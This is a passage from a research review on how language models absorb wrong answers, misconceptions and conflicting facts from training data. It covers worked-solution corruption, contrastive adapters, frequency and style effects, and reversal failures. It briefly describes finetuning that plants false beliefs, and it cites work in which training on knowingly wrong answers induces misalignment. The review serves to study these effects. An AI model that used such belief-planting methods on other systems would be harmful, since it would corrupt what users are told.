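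Liu and colleagues also trained models on the wrong final answers alone, without the working. These models reproduced the intended misconception less than 30% of the time, even after 1,600 examples. One reason may be that a wrong answer reveals little about how someone reached it. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) generated lines of reasoning that could explain students' wrong answers to 1,848 questions, and found at least two distinct routes to the same answer for 52.6% of them. Solving an equation in one step may also be hard for models of this size, whichever rule they follow. Training on bare answers still made the models trained on ten misconceptions less accurate when they were asked for correct solutions.

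Other recent work trains models to simulate mistakes so that they can help train teachers and test automated tutors. Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, generated flawed reasoning by checking misconceptions and wrong answers against each other. Models trained on this reasoning became better at simulating students' wrong answers, inferring the misconceptions behind them, and writing wrong multiple-choice options similar to those experts write.

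Prompting alone produces a much less convincing student. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026) told seven models with 4 to 120 billion weights to play a student who had just given a particular wrong answer. A simulated teacher then addressed the misconception behind the answer, addressed a different one, or only said that the answer was wrong. A student who really held the misconception should change their answer mainly after the first kind of feedback. On arithmetic problems, the largest model switched to the right answer in 96%, 94% and 93% of cases respectively, so it seems to have solved the problem again whatever the feedback was.

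Do and colleagues then used LoRA to finetune a 4-billion-weight Qwen model on about 7,000 examples of how such a student should respond. The gap between its responses to relevant feedback and to the other two kinds grew by about 55 percentage points. By this report's definition, the prompted models did not believe the misconceptions, because they gave them up at the first challenge. The finetuned model defended them better, but the study measured only its behaviour in the role, so it may only have learned to perform the role more convincingly.

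### Wrong conclusions, useful steps

A solution can reach a wrong answer through mostly correct steps. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) finetuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights on correct solutions written by people, and on a larger model's solutions, which ended in either a right or a wrong answer. The table gives the results for the 2-billion-weight version of Gemma 2.

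| Task | Human-written, correct | Model-written, wrong answer | Model-written, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| MATH (competition maths) | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| Countdown (number puzzle) | – | 16% | 36% |

Training on solutions with wrong answers worked better than training on human-written ones on every task that had both, but part of this advantage came from how the solutions were written. The larger model that wrote the wrong solutions belonged to the same Gemma 2 family as the smaller one, and its writing was easier for the smaller model to predict. At the start of training on MATH, the loss was about 0.58 on the larger model's writing and 0.86 on human writing. When the larger model paraphrased the human solutions, accuracy on MATH rose from 17% to 20% in the 2-billion-weight model and from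 30% to 37% in the 9-billion-weight one.

Comparing the two model-written sets is a fairer test of how much errors hurt training. Models trained on right answers did better on three of the four tasks. The difference was largest on Countdown, where the player must combine given numbers to hit a target exactly and one wrong operation spoils the result. The exception was GSM8K, which had only 594 training examples per set. All these figures are each model's best at any point in training, which makes small differences less reliable.

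Sorting solutions by their final answer is a crude way to separate good reasoning from bad. Chandra and colleagues read ten of the larger model's solutions with wrong answers and found only minor problems in six. They also read ten with right answers and found four fundamentally flawed. One solution counted the same combinations of school courses more than once and reached the correct total of nine by luck.

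Thoroughly bad reasoning did harm the model. The researchers had the larger model write solutions full of invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with solutions that reached the right answer. Accuracy on MATH fell as the share of bad solutions rose, from 23% with none to 18% at a quarter of the set, 14% at half, 12% at three quarters, and 8% when the model trained on nothing else. The model had scored 12% before any finetuning.

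*Hint Tuning* (2026) reports a larger benefit from keeping wrong answers. A model finetuned on all 1,000 collected solutions scored 50.0% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 43.3% for a model trained on only the 421 correct ones. On HMMT, another mathematics competition, the scores were 53.3% and 33.3%. Each competition set has 30 problems, so the differences are two and six problems. The full training set was more than twice as large, and it included long attempts at hard problems that filtering removed. The experiment is a good reason to keep those attempts, but it doesn't show that the model learned anything from their wrong conclusions.

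### Form before correctness

Finetuning on wrong solutions can also teach a model how to lay out a solution, which later training fills in with correct reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (Misra, Vinod and Dai, 2026), a program inserted errors into GSM8K solutions and carried them through to the final answer. The errors imitated six kinds of mistake that a model had made on similar problems, such as using the wrong operator or leaving out a step. The researchers finetuned OLMo 2, a model with 1 billion weights, on hundreds of versions of this data. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of two attempts was right. Average accuracy dropped from 43.6% to 13.8% as the share of corrupted solutions rose from zero to 100%.

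Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers, then brought every version back to about 60%. Even the worst one ended only 1.8 points below the model that had started from correct solutions. The full solutions were not needed. After finetuning on just eight three-line examples with wrong sums (one such example states that 655 and 115 make 26), reinforcement learning reached 69.3%, compared with 60.7% after finetuning on the full set of correct solutions and 35.0% with no finetuning. Eight examples with correct sums gave only 60.9%, so chance probably accounts for some of the difference, but nearly all the other small sets also led to better results than the full solutions.

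Misra and colleagues conclude that finetuning teaches form and reinforcement learning teaches function. Form matters partly because their test accepted answers only in an exact layout, which a model without finetuning often failed to produce. The recovery also depended on a kind of correction, since rewarding right answers separated them from wrong ones on the same kind of problem that the corrupted solutions had covered. A false date in a history worksheet gets no such correction unless a developer happens to include a question about it that a program can check.

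Before reinforcement learning, the most harmful data combined correct working with a wrong final answer, and the least harmful combined wrong working with a right one. This is to be expected when a test grades only the final answer. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) finetuned models with 1 and 1.7 billion weights on right answers with either right or wrong steps. The models often produced a right answer after wrong steps, in up to 72% of cases on one dataset. *Position* (2025) describes a similarly designed experiment in which training on wrong steps led to higher accuracy than training on right ones, but *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* also reports a setting in which wrong steps lowered accuracy. A high score after such training is therefore not evidence that the model has learned a sound method.

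### Wrong answers as a contrast

Wrong answers can also help a model to separate what is true from what is merely plausible, provided that something keeps the two apart. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, trained two LoRA adapters for Mistral, a model with 7 billion weights. One learned to give the right answers to school science questions. The other learned to give wrong ones, taken from the multiple-choice options. To choose an answer $a$ to a question $q$, the combined system compares the probabilities from both adapters:

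$$\text{score}(a) = \log p_{+}(a \mid q) - \log p_{-}(a \mid q)$$

One question is what a flower can become, and the options include "a fruit" and "a leaf". If the adapter trained on right answers gives "a leaf" a probability of 0.30 and "a fruit" 0.25, it would choose wrongly by itself. But if the other adapter gives "a leaf" 0.40 and "a fruit" 0.05, dividing the first adapter's probabilities by the second's gives 0.75 for "a leaf" and 5 for "a fruit", so the system chooses "a fruit".

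On ARC, accuracy rose from 60.0% to 66.3% with right answers alone and to 81.2% with both adapters. Most of the increase came early, with nearly 15 points added when the number of wrong answers went from 64 to 128. That is far too few examples to supply the facts that the test questions need. Hamdan and Yuret infer that the model already had the knowledge and that the wrong answers taught it to tell a correct answer from a nearly correct one. Plausible wrong answers worked best, but unrelated sentences from another test still brought accuracy to 70%.

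Part of this skill may be superficial, because wrong options differ from right ones in ways that have nothing to do with the question. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim, 2026) found that right options tend to name more common concepts. Always choosing the option with the largest number of related Wikipedia passages, without looking at the question, beat random guessing by up to 9.0%. An adapter trained on wrong options could pick up the same pattern.

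The adapter trained on wrong answers was a poor model by itself. On new questions it raised the probability of plausible wrong answers and lowered that of right ones, much as one would expect from the student models. The benefit came from subtracting its predictions, which requires someone to have sorted the right answers from the wrong ones beforehand. Hamdan and Yuret also note that the combined system cannot easily write text. Ordinary next-token training has no subtraction step, so wrong answers in a pretraining corpus would not help in this way. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that training a model on answers it takes to be wrong can also induce misalignment.

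### Reading errors in a prompt

Prompting a model doesn't change its weights, so the effects of a prompt are a poor guide to what training on the same text would do. *No Need for Explanations* (Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, most with 35 to 141 billion weights, on new tasks after showing them eight maths problems in the prompt. Each problem came with only a correct solution, a wrong and a correct solution, or both solutions and an explanation of the error.

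The models did best when they saw both wrong and correct solutions without an explanation. That format beat the one with explanations in 88% of comparisons and correct solutions alone in 85%, though on solving new problems the average gains were only 1.9 and 1.6 percentage points, respectively. The wrong solutions seem to have helped by more than adding text, because the format also beat a prompt of similar length with fourteen correct solutions in over 80% of comparisons. Alazraki and colleagues suggest that explanations constrain the model too tightly. People seem to differ, since Alemdag and colleagues found that learners gained more from errors that came with an explanation.

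Alazraki and colleagues showed models the correct solution alongside each wrong one and left out only the explanation. Their result therefore doesn't show that models learn from mistakes without correction, though it is sometimes taken as evidence of this. They also left finetuning to future work.

A small finetuning study, *From Classroom to Context Window* (Arif, 2026), suggests a different problem with explanations. Arif trained Pythia, a model with 410 million weights, to correct the English of language learners. On a 0–100 scale that rewards accurate corrections, the model scored 31.3 after training on pairs of wrong and corrected sentences. When each training pair also included a grammatical explanation, the model scored 64.2 if the test supplied explanations and 11.7 if it did not. A program had derived the explanations from the known corrections, so they revealed part of the answer,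 and the model came to depend on them.

An uncorrected wrong answer in a prompt can be fairly harmless if the model can check it. *SemVerBench* (2026) gave models 61 hard questions about which versions of a software package satisfy a stated rule. A tentative wrong hint typically changed no more than two answers, while a tentative right hint raised the accuracy of one model, Sonnet, from 67% to 97%. The models could test either hint against the rule in the question, which they could not do with a hint about an obscure historical fact.

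### Wrong options and trick questions

Multiple-choice tests are probably among the most common sources of deliberately wrong text, because most questions contain several false options and one true option. Yet no published study appears to have pretrained models on such questions with and without the right option marked, and then tested which options the models treated as true.

The closest pretraining evidence comes from *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024), which put test questions into the training data to see how much they inflated scores. Models benefited less from seeing questions about a reading passage when three wrong options were added, although they still beat a baseline that hadn't seen the questions. In a second test based on children's books, removing the wrong options from the training questions increased the benefit. The wrong options may have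 interfered with learning the right answer, but adding or removing them also changed the format of the questions. It is also unclear from the scores whether a model took any wrong option to be true.

The finetuning results suggest that the layout matters. A list of lettered options strongly signals a test, as does the heading "Find the mistake", and a model could learn to expect false statements there without repeating them elsewhere. Hamdan and Yuret trained their wrong-answer adapter on documents that lack this signal and present a wrong option as the plain answer to a question. The algebra experiments suggest that a wrong option on its own would rarely teach the misconception behind it, though a model could still memorise the option.

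A trick question such as "Why are bats blind?" has a false premise, and a reader who looks for a reason has already accepted it. Language models often accept such premises too. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, on 120 questions with a false premise and 120 sound ones. Under an ordinary prompt, the model explicitly disputed none of the false premises. When told to challenge false premises, it disputed 74% of them, but it also objected to 57% of the sound questions, for example by denying that the ointment Neosporin is an antibiotic. With the same instruction, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights disputed 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound questions. The instruction made both models more likely to object, but not much better at telling false premises from sound ones.

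Llama distinguished false premises from sound questions better when a separately trained classifier decided which questions it should challenge. With the classifier, it disputed 42% of the false premises and only 14% of the sound questions.

Those are all prompting results, and no study appears to have trained a model on uncorrected trick questions to see whether it adopts their premises. The closest evidence is from synthetic document finetuning, in which every document takes the same false claim for granted. Slocum and colleagues produced fairly robust beliefs this way, but they used 40,000 documents for a single claim. A textbook usually has only a few trick questions, and other texts on the subject may well contradict their premises.

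## Which answer wins when the corpus holds both right and wrong ones?

Models are most likely to learn a wrong answer when the error is consistent and frequent. Small models trained from scratch on equal numbers of right and wrong maths solutions usually favour the right answer if the errors vary at random, but favour the two about equally if the errors follow one consistent rule. Continued pretraining and finetuning of models with up to 7 billion weights suggest that frequency also matters for facts. When two conflicting versions are equally common, the one written in a formal style has a modest advantage.

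### Every problem solved twice

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, removed the usual reasons for a model to favour the truth. The main corpus has 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appears twice with worked steps, once solved correctly and once with an error. Right and wrong solutions are therefore equally common and share a format, and nothing in the text marks which are correct.

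One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, and the correct answer is 2x + 15. In the random version of the corpus, a program changes one step to something plausible but wrong. The solution might end in 2x + 11, and the next problem has an unrelated error. In the coherent version, a single false rule produces all the errors for each type of problem. One such rule is to multiply only the first term in a bracket, which turns 3(2x + 5) into 6x + 5 and the final answer into 2x + 5.

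Krestnikov trained models with 3.5, 12, 26 and 86 million weights on each version, with four runs per size. Even the largest is smaller than the models Ye and colleagues trained on retry data.

### Counting all the wrong answers

When the errors vary, comparing the probability of the right solution with that of a single wrong one overstates a model's preference for the truth. Suppose that half the texts containing 1/2 + 1/3 give 5/6, and that the other half contain ten different wrong answers in equal numbers. A model that copies these frequencies gives 5/6 a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%. Compared with any one wrong answer, 5/6 has 50/(50 + 5), or 91%, of their combined probability. But the model has no preference for the truth, since it gives a wrong answer half the time.

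Krestnikov's remedy is to count every wrong solution that the error program can produce, about 12 per problem on average:

$$\text{aggregate share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

In the fraction example, the aggregate share is 50/(50 + 10 × 5), or 50%. It would also be 50% if all the wrong texts gave 2/5. A share above 50% means the model gives the right answer more probability than its frequency in the corpus explains.

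A share below 50% is harder to interpret, because a model that hasn't learned the maths also assigns probability to wrong answers. In a related arithmetic test, models trained on a corpus with no errors should have scored 100%. The one with 86 million weights scored 99.7%, but the one with 3.5 million scored 64.1%.

### Random errors lose ground and coherent ones do not

The table shows the right answer's share of the probability. The second column compares the right answer only with the one error that the corpus contained for each problem.

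| Weights | Random errors, aggregate share | Random errors, against one error | Coherent errors, aggregate share | Coherent errors, solutions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

Against random errors, the largest model gave the right answer a 59.0% share, nine points more than the answer's frequency in the corpus explains. Comparing the right answer with just one error makes this preference look three times as large, and suggests a preference in the smaller models, where the aggregate share shows none. On a second corpus, where each problem had either a right or a wrong solution, the largest model scored 59.4%, and the preference was already present in the model with 12 million weights.

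When the errors were coherent, the right answer never won more than half the time. Its share was slightly below 50%, mostly because the false solutions were about half a character shorter on average and shorter text tends to be more probable. When the two solutions were the same length, its share was close to 50%.

The difference is larger in the models' written answers. Krestnikov had each model solve 500 problems by always choosing the most probable next character. The largest model got 52.8% right after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with coherent ones. The smallest got 31.1% and 20.8%, although its aggregate share showed no preference for the truth.

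A model can write the right answer without any such preference if no single error gets much probability, as in the iGSM experiment. A coherent error doesn't have to share its probability with other wrong answers. On factoring problems, the largest model scored 70.4% after training with random errors and 38.3% after training with coherent ones. No model solved any of the multi-step arithmetic problems.

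Adding more random errors did not eliminate the preference for right answers either. With four wrong solutions for every right one, a model that copied frequencies would give the right answer 20% of the time, but the largest model gave it 36% of the time.

### When the problem reveals which error comes next

A false rule can produce different kinds of error on different problems and still be predictable. Krestnikov tested this with multiplications whose product was wrong by one of ten fixed amounts. He calls whatever determines the amount the "selector". In the easiest version, the selector was the last digit of one number in the problem. A number ending in 3 might always make the product 7 too large, for example. A model can learn this selector, but no model learned one that depended on all the numbers in the problem.

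The models in this test use Qwen3, a newer design, and have up to 3.08 billion weights. The test problems were not in their training data. The table gives the right answer's aggregate share.

| What determines the wrong answer | 418 million | 474 million | 1.12 billion | 2.16 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| All the numbers in the problem | 56.1% | 54.8% | – | 53.2% | 54.6% |
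| One consistent rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| The last digit of one number | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |

When the model could learn the selector, the right answer's share was about 12 points lower than it was against random errors. Selectors that depended on two or three digits were harder to learn, and with them the share was 48 to 49%.

Krestnikov compared the right answer with only the wrong answer that the selector picked. The right one still had 65% of the probability in the model with 474 million weights, so it would be too strong to say that these models preferred the false answer. The rest of the shortfall came from other wrong answers in the set, so the models may have just been less sure of the right one. The corpora also contained different problems, and one corpus may have been harder to learn than the other.

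The preference for the truth over random errors did not grow as model size increased from 418 million to 3.08 billion weights. However, all these models trained on the same amount of text, less than one pass through the corpus, so the larger ones may have been undertrained.

### The compression theory and an exceptional rule

The first version of Krestnikov's paper made a bolder argument, which the title still reflects. A model that predicts text well also compresses it, and one correct rule takes less space to store than thousands of unrelated errors. On this theory, the more space a false system takes to store, the more strongly training should favour the truth.

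In two experiments that seemed to support the theory, the right answer's apparent gain came from spreading the same probability over more wrong answers. In the first, the corpus mixed several false rules at random for each type of problem. Moving from one false rule to two raised the proportion of problems on which the right answer beat a wrong one from 47% to 79%, but the right answer's share of the probability against all the wrong answers combined stayed at 48%. In the second, a single false rule used a table of 1 to 64 constants. As the table grew, the right answer's share rose from 56% to 72% against one wrong answer but fell from 56% to 51% against all of them combined.

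Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that the preference for truth grows with the complexity of the false system. The current version also drops the claims that the preference exists at every model size and that models do worse than chance against coherent errors. It keeps compression only as a possible interpretation.

One coherent rule did lose to the truth. It added the same constant to the first product in a solution and left the later steps correct. The right answer's share was 62.6% in the smallest model, 55.6% in the one with 86 million weights, and above 50% in every run. Krestnikov has no explanation for this. Perhaps the model must work out the correct product before it can add the constant, so the false answer takes more computation than the true one. That would fit the smaller advantage in the larger model, but nobody has tested it. The fraction error would not have this disadvantage,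 since it takes less computation than the correct method.

These corpora also leave out much of what surrounds an error in real text. In a test on 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, Krestnikov replaced names consistently throughout half of the training text, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The models assigned the true version a higher probability in only 46 to 49% of cases. But the false version of the world was complete and as common as the real one, whereas a real misconception appears alongside correct text on related topics, which it may contradict.

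Such contradictions may help the right answer win. When Krestnikov added checks from other kinds of problem to the coherent false solutions, the right solution won 60 to 71% of comparisons, up from about half. Krestnikov did not measure the aggregate share for this condition, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Misconceptions and slips in teaching text

A misconception in a teacher's handbook is a coherent error. *MalruleLib* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) turns 101 documented misconceptions from school maths into programs, drawing on 67 research sources. One program reproduces the fraction error, and another borrows in subtraction without reducing the next digit, which turns 408 − 384 into 124 instead of 24. The work continues a tradition that began in the 1970s with BUGGY, which modelled pupils' errors as small changes to a correct procedure. Because a program can reproduce these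 errors, a language model could learn to predict them.

Many misconceptions also depend on features of the problem. For example, the borrowing error occurs only when a subtraction requires borrowing. Such features are in the model's input, much as the last digit that determined the error was in the input to Krestnikov's models. A model has nothing from which to predict a careless slip, such as writing 7 × 8 = 54 once in a long solution.

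A find-the-mistake exercise with a random slip should therefore do less harm than one with a classic misconception, if both are equally common and neither has a heading or correction. But teachers have good reason to print the misconceptions that pupils actually hold. These may do less harm when several apply to the same problem, because the wrong answers would then be divided among them and the right answer could remain the most probable one.

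Finetuning on arithmetic gives a similar result. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) reports that small models trained to handle longer and longer numbers kept performing well even when random answers replaced up to 80% of the correct ones. Training on a model's own answers did more harm than training on randomly corrupted answers of similar accuracy. A model's own mistakes tend to follow a pattern, so one would expect this result if coherent errors are more harmful than random ones.

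Copying can give a random error some of the same advantage. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) describes the problem in datasets that researchers extract from scientific papers. When several independent sources report a quantity, the correct values outnumber a random error in one of them. But a wrong value copied from paper to paper through citations can come to outnumber the right one, and then no statistical method can identify the true value without information about where the values came from or a check against physics. Similarly, if hundreds of websites reprint a worksheet with one wrong answer, that answer could outnumber the right one. A model might memorise the error, but it would have no false rule to apply to other questions.

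### How often each answer appears

When the error is coherent, a modest majority is enough for the more frequent answer to usually win. Krestnikov varied the mix of right and wrong solutions for models with 3.5 million weights and counted the problems on which the wrong solution was more probable than the right one. When 60% of the solutions were wrong, the wrong one won on 72% of problems. This rose to 85% when 70% were wrong and 90% when 80% were wrong. The bias described above does not affect these figures, because each problem has only one wrong answer.

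Larger models that already know the truth seem to resist wrong answers for longer. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on texts about 52 well-known facts. Some texts gave the right answer, and the rest gave the same plausible wrong answer for each fact every time, such as that ice hockey is played with a ball instead of a puck. The texts imitated news reports, encyclopedias, forums, social media and academic writing.

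| Share of texts with the wrong answer | Responses with the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | over 55%, up to about 64% |

A further 25 to 35% of responses typically matched neither answer, and this proportion changed little as the false texts increased. The models therefore mostly switched from the right answer to the wrong one, without a period of growing doubt. The switches were often abrupt. When all the texts were false, a visible shift came after about 1,000 training steps. (The paper's summary says that over 55% of responses were wrong once half the texts were false, but its detailed results put that figure at 27 to 33%.)

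Some of the models also reasoned from the wrong answers. When Churina and colleagues asked them to justify an answer, models early in training invented supporting facts, such as that helium has four protons. In this report, believing a claim includes reasoning from it in this way. Later in training, the models kept the wrong answers but their justifications broke down into repetition, so the training had damaged more than their factual knowledge. The training text covered only these 52 facts, so it was much more concentrated than a normal corpus.

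In ordinary pretraining, a fact's frequency also predicts whether a model learns it less reliably than these percentages suggest. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked how often facts appeared in the training text and whether models could recall them at different stages of training. Models generally recalled frequent facts better, but they forgot some that had appeared more than a thousand times and learned some that had appeared ten times or fewer. The study did not test conflicting true and false versions of the same fact.

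For most school topics, correct answers should be far more common in the corpus than wrong ones. The exceptions are topics where exercises make up much of the available text, especially if the answers are in separate documents that the model may not connect with the questions.

### Style as a tiebreaker

When two versions of a fact are equally common, a model tends to favour the one in the more formal text. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting sets of facts, including a birth date, a birthplace and a university. Five short biographies in one style gave the first set, and five in another style gave the second. They finetuned LLaMA-2, a model with 7 billion weights, on all the biographies, then compared the probabilities it assigned to the two versions in short, neutral sentences.

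| Styles in conflict | How often the model favoured the first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper or novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report or novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper or social media | 60.7% |
| Correct or poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report or social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper or scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media or novel | 50.2% |

The preference for newspapers over novels was just as strong when the test sentences imitated a novel, so the model wasn't simply matching their style. The preference varied by type of fact, from 80% for birth dates to 55% for employers. It also varied between models. The 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model favoured newspapers over social media 77% of the time, and smaller Pythia models did so less strongly.

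Li and colleagues suggest that models learn which styles tend to agree with the rest of the corpus. They tested this by putting the names of invented newspapers at the start of the biographies. For some people, they also added texts in a neutral style, with nine supporting the facts from one group of newspapers for every one supporting the other group. The model then also favoured the first group's facts about people who had no added texts. When the added texts supported both groups equally, the model had no preference.

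The same method worked on real styles. Finetuning on data in which newspapers and novels had equal support removed the model's preference for newspapers, and giving novels nine times as much support reversed it. This is good evidence that agreement with other texts can create such a preference, and one reason to think that source tags might work. It is weaker evidence about where the original preference came from, because Li and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the experiment in pretraining.

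Textbooks and printed worksheets are formal and well spelled, and most of what they state is true. A model that has learned to associate this style with accuracy might give more weight to a planted error in a textbook, if it is unmarked by a heading or other cue, than to an error in a pupil's misspelled homework.

The style effect is small enough that repetition can probably overcome it. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models prompts in which sources contradicted each other. The models favoured governments and newspapers over individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's claim reversed this preference. These results come from prompts rather than training data, and no study appears to have measured how many repetitions in training would outweigh a difference in style.

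### The losing answer can remain in the model

A model that gives the right answer may still have learned the wrong one. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) continued the pretraining of four models with 1 to 4 billion weights on biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of these people had two biographies that disagreed about one fact, such as where the person had studied. When each version appeared in one text and nothing else distinguished them, the models gave the second version for about half of the people.

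Models trained with and without the contradictions both became steadily more confident from layer to layer until the last few layers, where the models trained with contradictions became less certain as probability moved to the competing answer. When the researchers strengthened the parts of the network that supported the other answer, the output changed in 84 to 99% of cases. For contradictions about real people and events, the same intervention worked in only 48 to 78% of cases, perhaps because earlier training had already mixed the two answers in more complicated ways.

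Pham and colleagues tentatively conclude that a model stores competing answers separately and gives whichever one the prompt activates more strongly. A model could then answer correctly in ordinary conversation but give a worksheet's wrong answer when a pupil pastes in a question that looks like the worksheet.

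## Can an answer key in another document undo a wrong answer?

A separate key that lists only item numbers and verdicts probably does little to undo a false statement. A key that restates the truth in full should do more, because it is itself a correct text. No published study appears to have trained a model on worksheets and their separate keys, so the evidence comes from finetuning on invented facts, from how released models treat retracted papers, and from a small experiment in which a model trained on its own answers.

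### From "12: false" to the right year

Suppose item 12 on a history worksheet titled "Worksheet 7: true or false?" is "Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles in 1918". The right year is 1919. The teacher's guide, a separate document, gives the answers for Worksheet 7 as "11: true. 12: false. 13: true." A pupil who has both documents can see that item 12 is wrong.

A language model usually reads the two documents far apart in training. If the key is to help when someone later asks about the treaty, the model has to do three things:

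1. Identify the item. The "12" in the key must lead to this statement and not to the twelfth item of some other worksheet.
2. Join two documents that it has never seen together.
3. Update the claim itself. The model must stop expecting "1918" after "Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles in". Since the key doesn't give the right year, the model must also get 1919 from somewhere else.

Training gives the model very little push to connect the answer key to the worksheet. On the key's page, the loss falls when the model gives more probability to "false" after "12:". An even guess between true and false gives a loss of 0.69 per item, so remembering the worksheet could lower the loss by at most that much. The treaty doesn't appear on the page, so the page doesn't directly train what the model writes about it.

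A fuller answer key might read "12. False. Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles in 1919." Training on that sentence raises the probability of 1919 whether or not the model has memorized the worksheet. The worksheet and key then have the same effect as any other pair of documents that give wrong and right versions of a fact. Including the correct fact in the key matters most for obscure claims, when the rest of the corpus doesn't clearly support one answer.

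### Finding the item by its number

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested something close to the first step. They finetuned GPT-2 Large (774 million weights) until it could recite most of a set of Wikipedia passages when given their labels. They then asked it for single sentences by their number in the passage. The model got 34.5% right, and most of those were first sentences. It got 97.0% right when the passage was in the prompt, and 98.5% when it first recited the whole passage from memory. The model had therefore stored the text but could rarely start reciting from the middle.

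Document numbers didn't help much either. The researchers asked questions such as when Chopin became a French citizen "according to Document #3022". The model answered 24.3% of the questions correctly with the right document number, 23.3% with a wrong one and 22.0% with none. When the model recited the passage first, the figure rose to 57.7%.

GPT-2 is a small, old model, and larger ones may be better at this. But the test was also easier in one respect than using a real answer key, because every document in the test had its own number. Thousands of real worksheets have an item 12, and many are called Worksheet 7.

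### Working backwards from the claim

Someone who asks about the treaty mentions the claim but not its item number. To use the key, the model would have to recall the number from the claim. But the worksheet prints "12" before the claim, so it trains the model to predict the claim from the number.

Models are bad at such reversals. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) finetuned GPT-3 on invented facts about people, such as who directed a certain film. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, all with the name and description in the same order. When the name came first in training, the 175-billion-weight model gave the right description for 50.0% of names but the right name for 0.0% of descriptions, and it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. When the description came first, the model gave the right name for 96.7% of descriptions but the right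 description for only 0.1% of names. Including other facts in both orders did not help.

A further experiment used training documents more like an answer key, with instructions for which answer to give to which question. Llama-1 models gave the required answer over 80% of the time when the question came before the answer in the instruction, but less than 7% of the time when the answer came first.

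These results come from finetuning, but GPT-4 showed a similar gap with facts about real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Berglund and colleagues could not inspect GPT-4's training data, so they treat this result as tentative. They also found that models reverse a fact easily when it is in the prompt.

Work from 2026 supports the view that word order causes reversal failures. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) used controlled data to separate word order from meaning, and found that the models had learned inverse relations. Training on facts in both orders largely removed the failure. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves for a simplified model that training in one direction leaves the weights needed for the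 other at zero. Some training methods teach reversal, but Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that they work only if the model also has to predict the item that normally comes first. Even then, the network seemed to store the two directions as separate entries.

A key that repeats each claim before its verdict would avoid this problem, because the question and the key would share the same words in the same order.

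### Joining facts from separate documents

Models can sometimes use a training document that the prompt never mentions, which researchers call out-of-context reasoning. In *Taken out of context* (2023), models were finetuned on descriptions of fictional chatbots, including one called Pangolin that replies in German. When told to play Pangolin, a model replied in German. This was harder when the prompt referred only to "Latent's AI assistant" and a separate document stated that the company Latent had released Pangolin. GPT-3 still replied in German to most inputs under one prompt, but its overall scores were low.

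There is also evidence that models can combine many weak clues. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes work by Treutlein and colleagues in which finetuned models worked out a hidden concept from scattered examples, none of which was enough to identify it on its own. But those examples were all clues to the same concept, whereas a worksheet and its key may share only a title and a number. According to *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), deducing something from a training statement requires a keyword that appears in both the statement and the question, and a key entry like "12: false" would share no keyword with a question about Versailles.

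Getting from the claim to the verdict also takes two steps, one to the item number and one to the key. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested this kind of recall with invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They finetuned four models, including GPT-4o and the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, on 693 such pairs. For 450 pairs, training also included the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with its answer. They then tested the models on the combined questions for the other 243.

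The models recalled the separate facts almost perfectly. On questions that combined those facts, they did well when they could write out the intermediate step, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. A model could in principle use an answer key the same way, by first recalling the worksheet and then its key, but an ordinary question about a treaty gives it no cue to recall a worksheet.

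The result depended on where the facts came from:

| Where the model learned the two facts | Answering at once |
|---|---|
| Separate finetuning documents | chance |
| The same finetuning document | above chance |
| Both in the prompt | above chance |
| One in finetuning, one in pretraining | about 20% correct |

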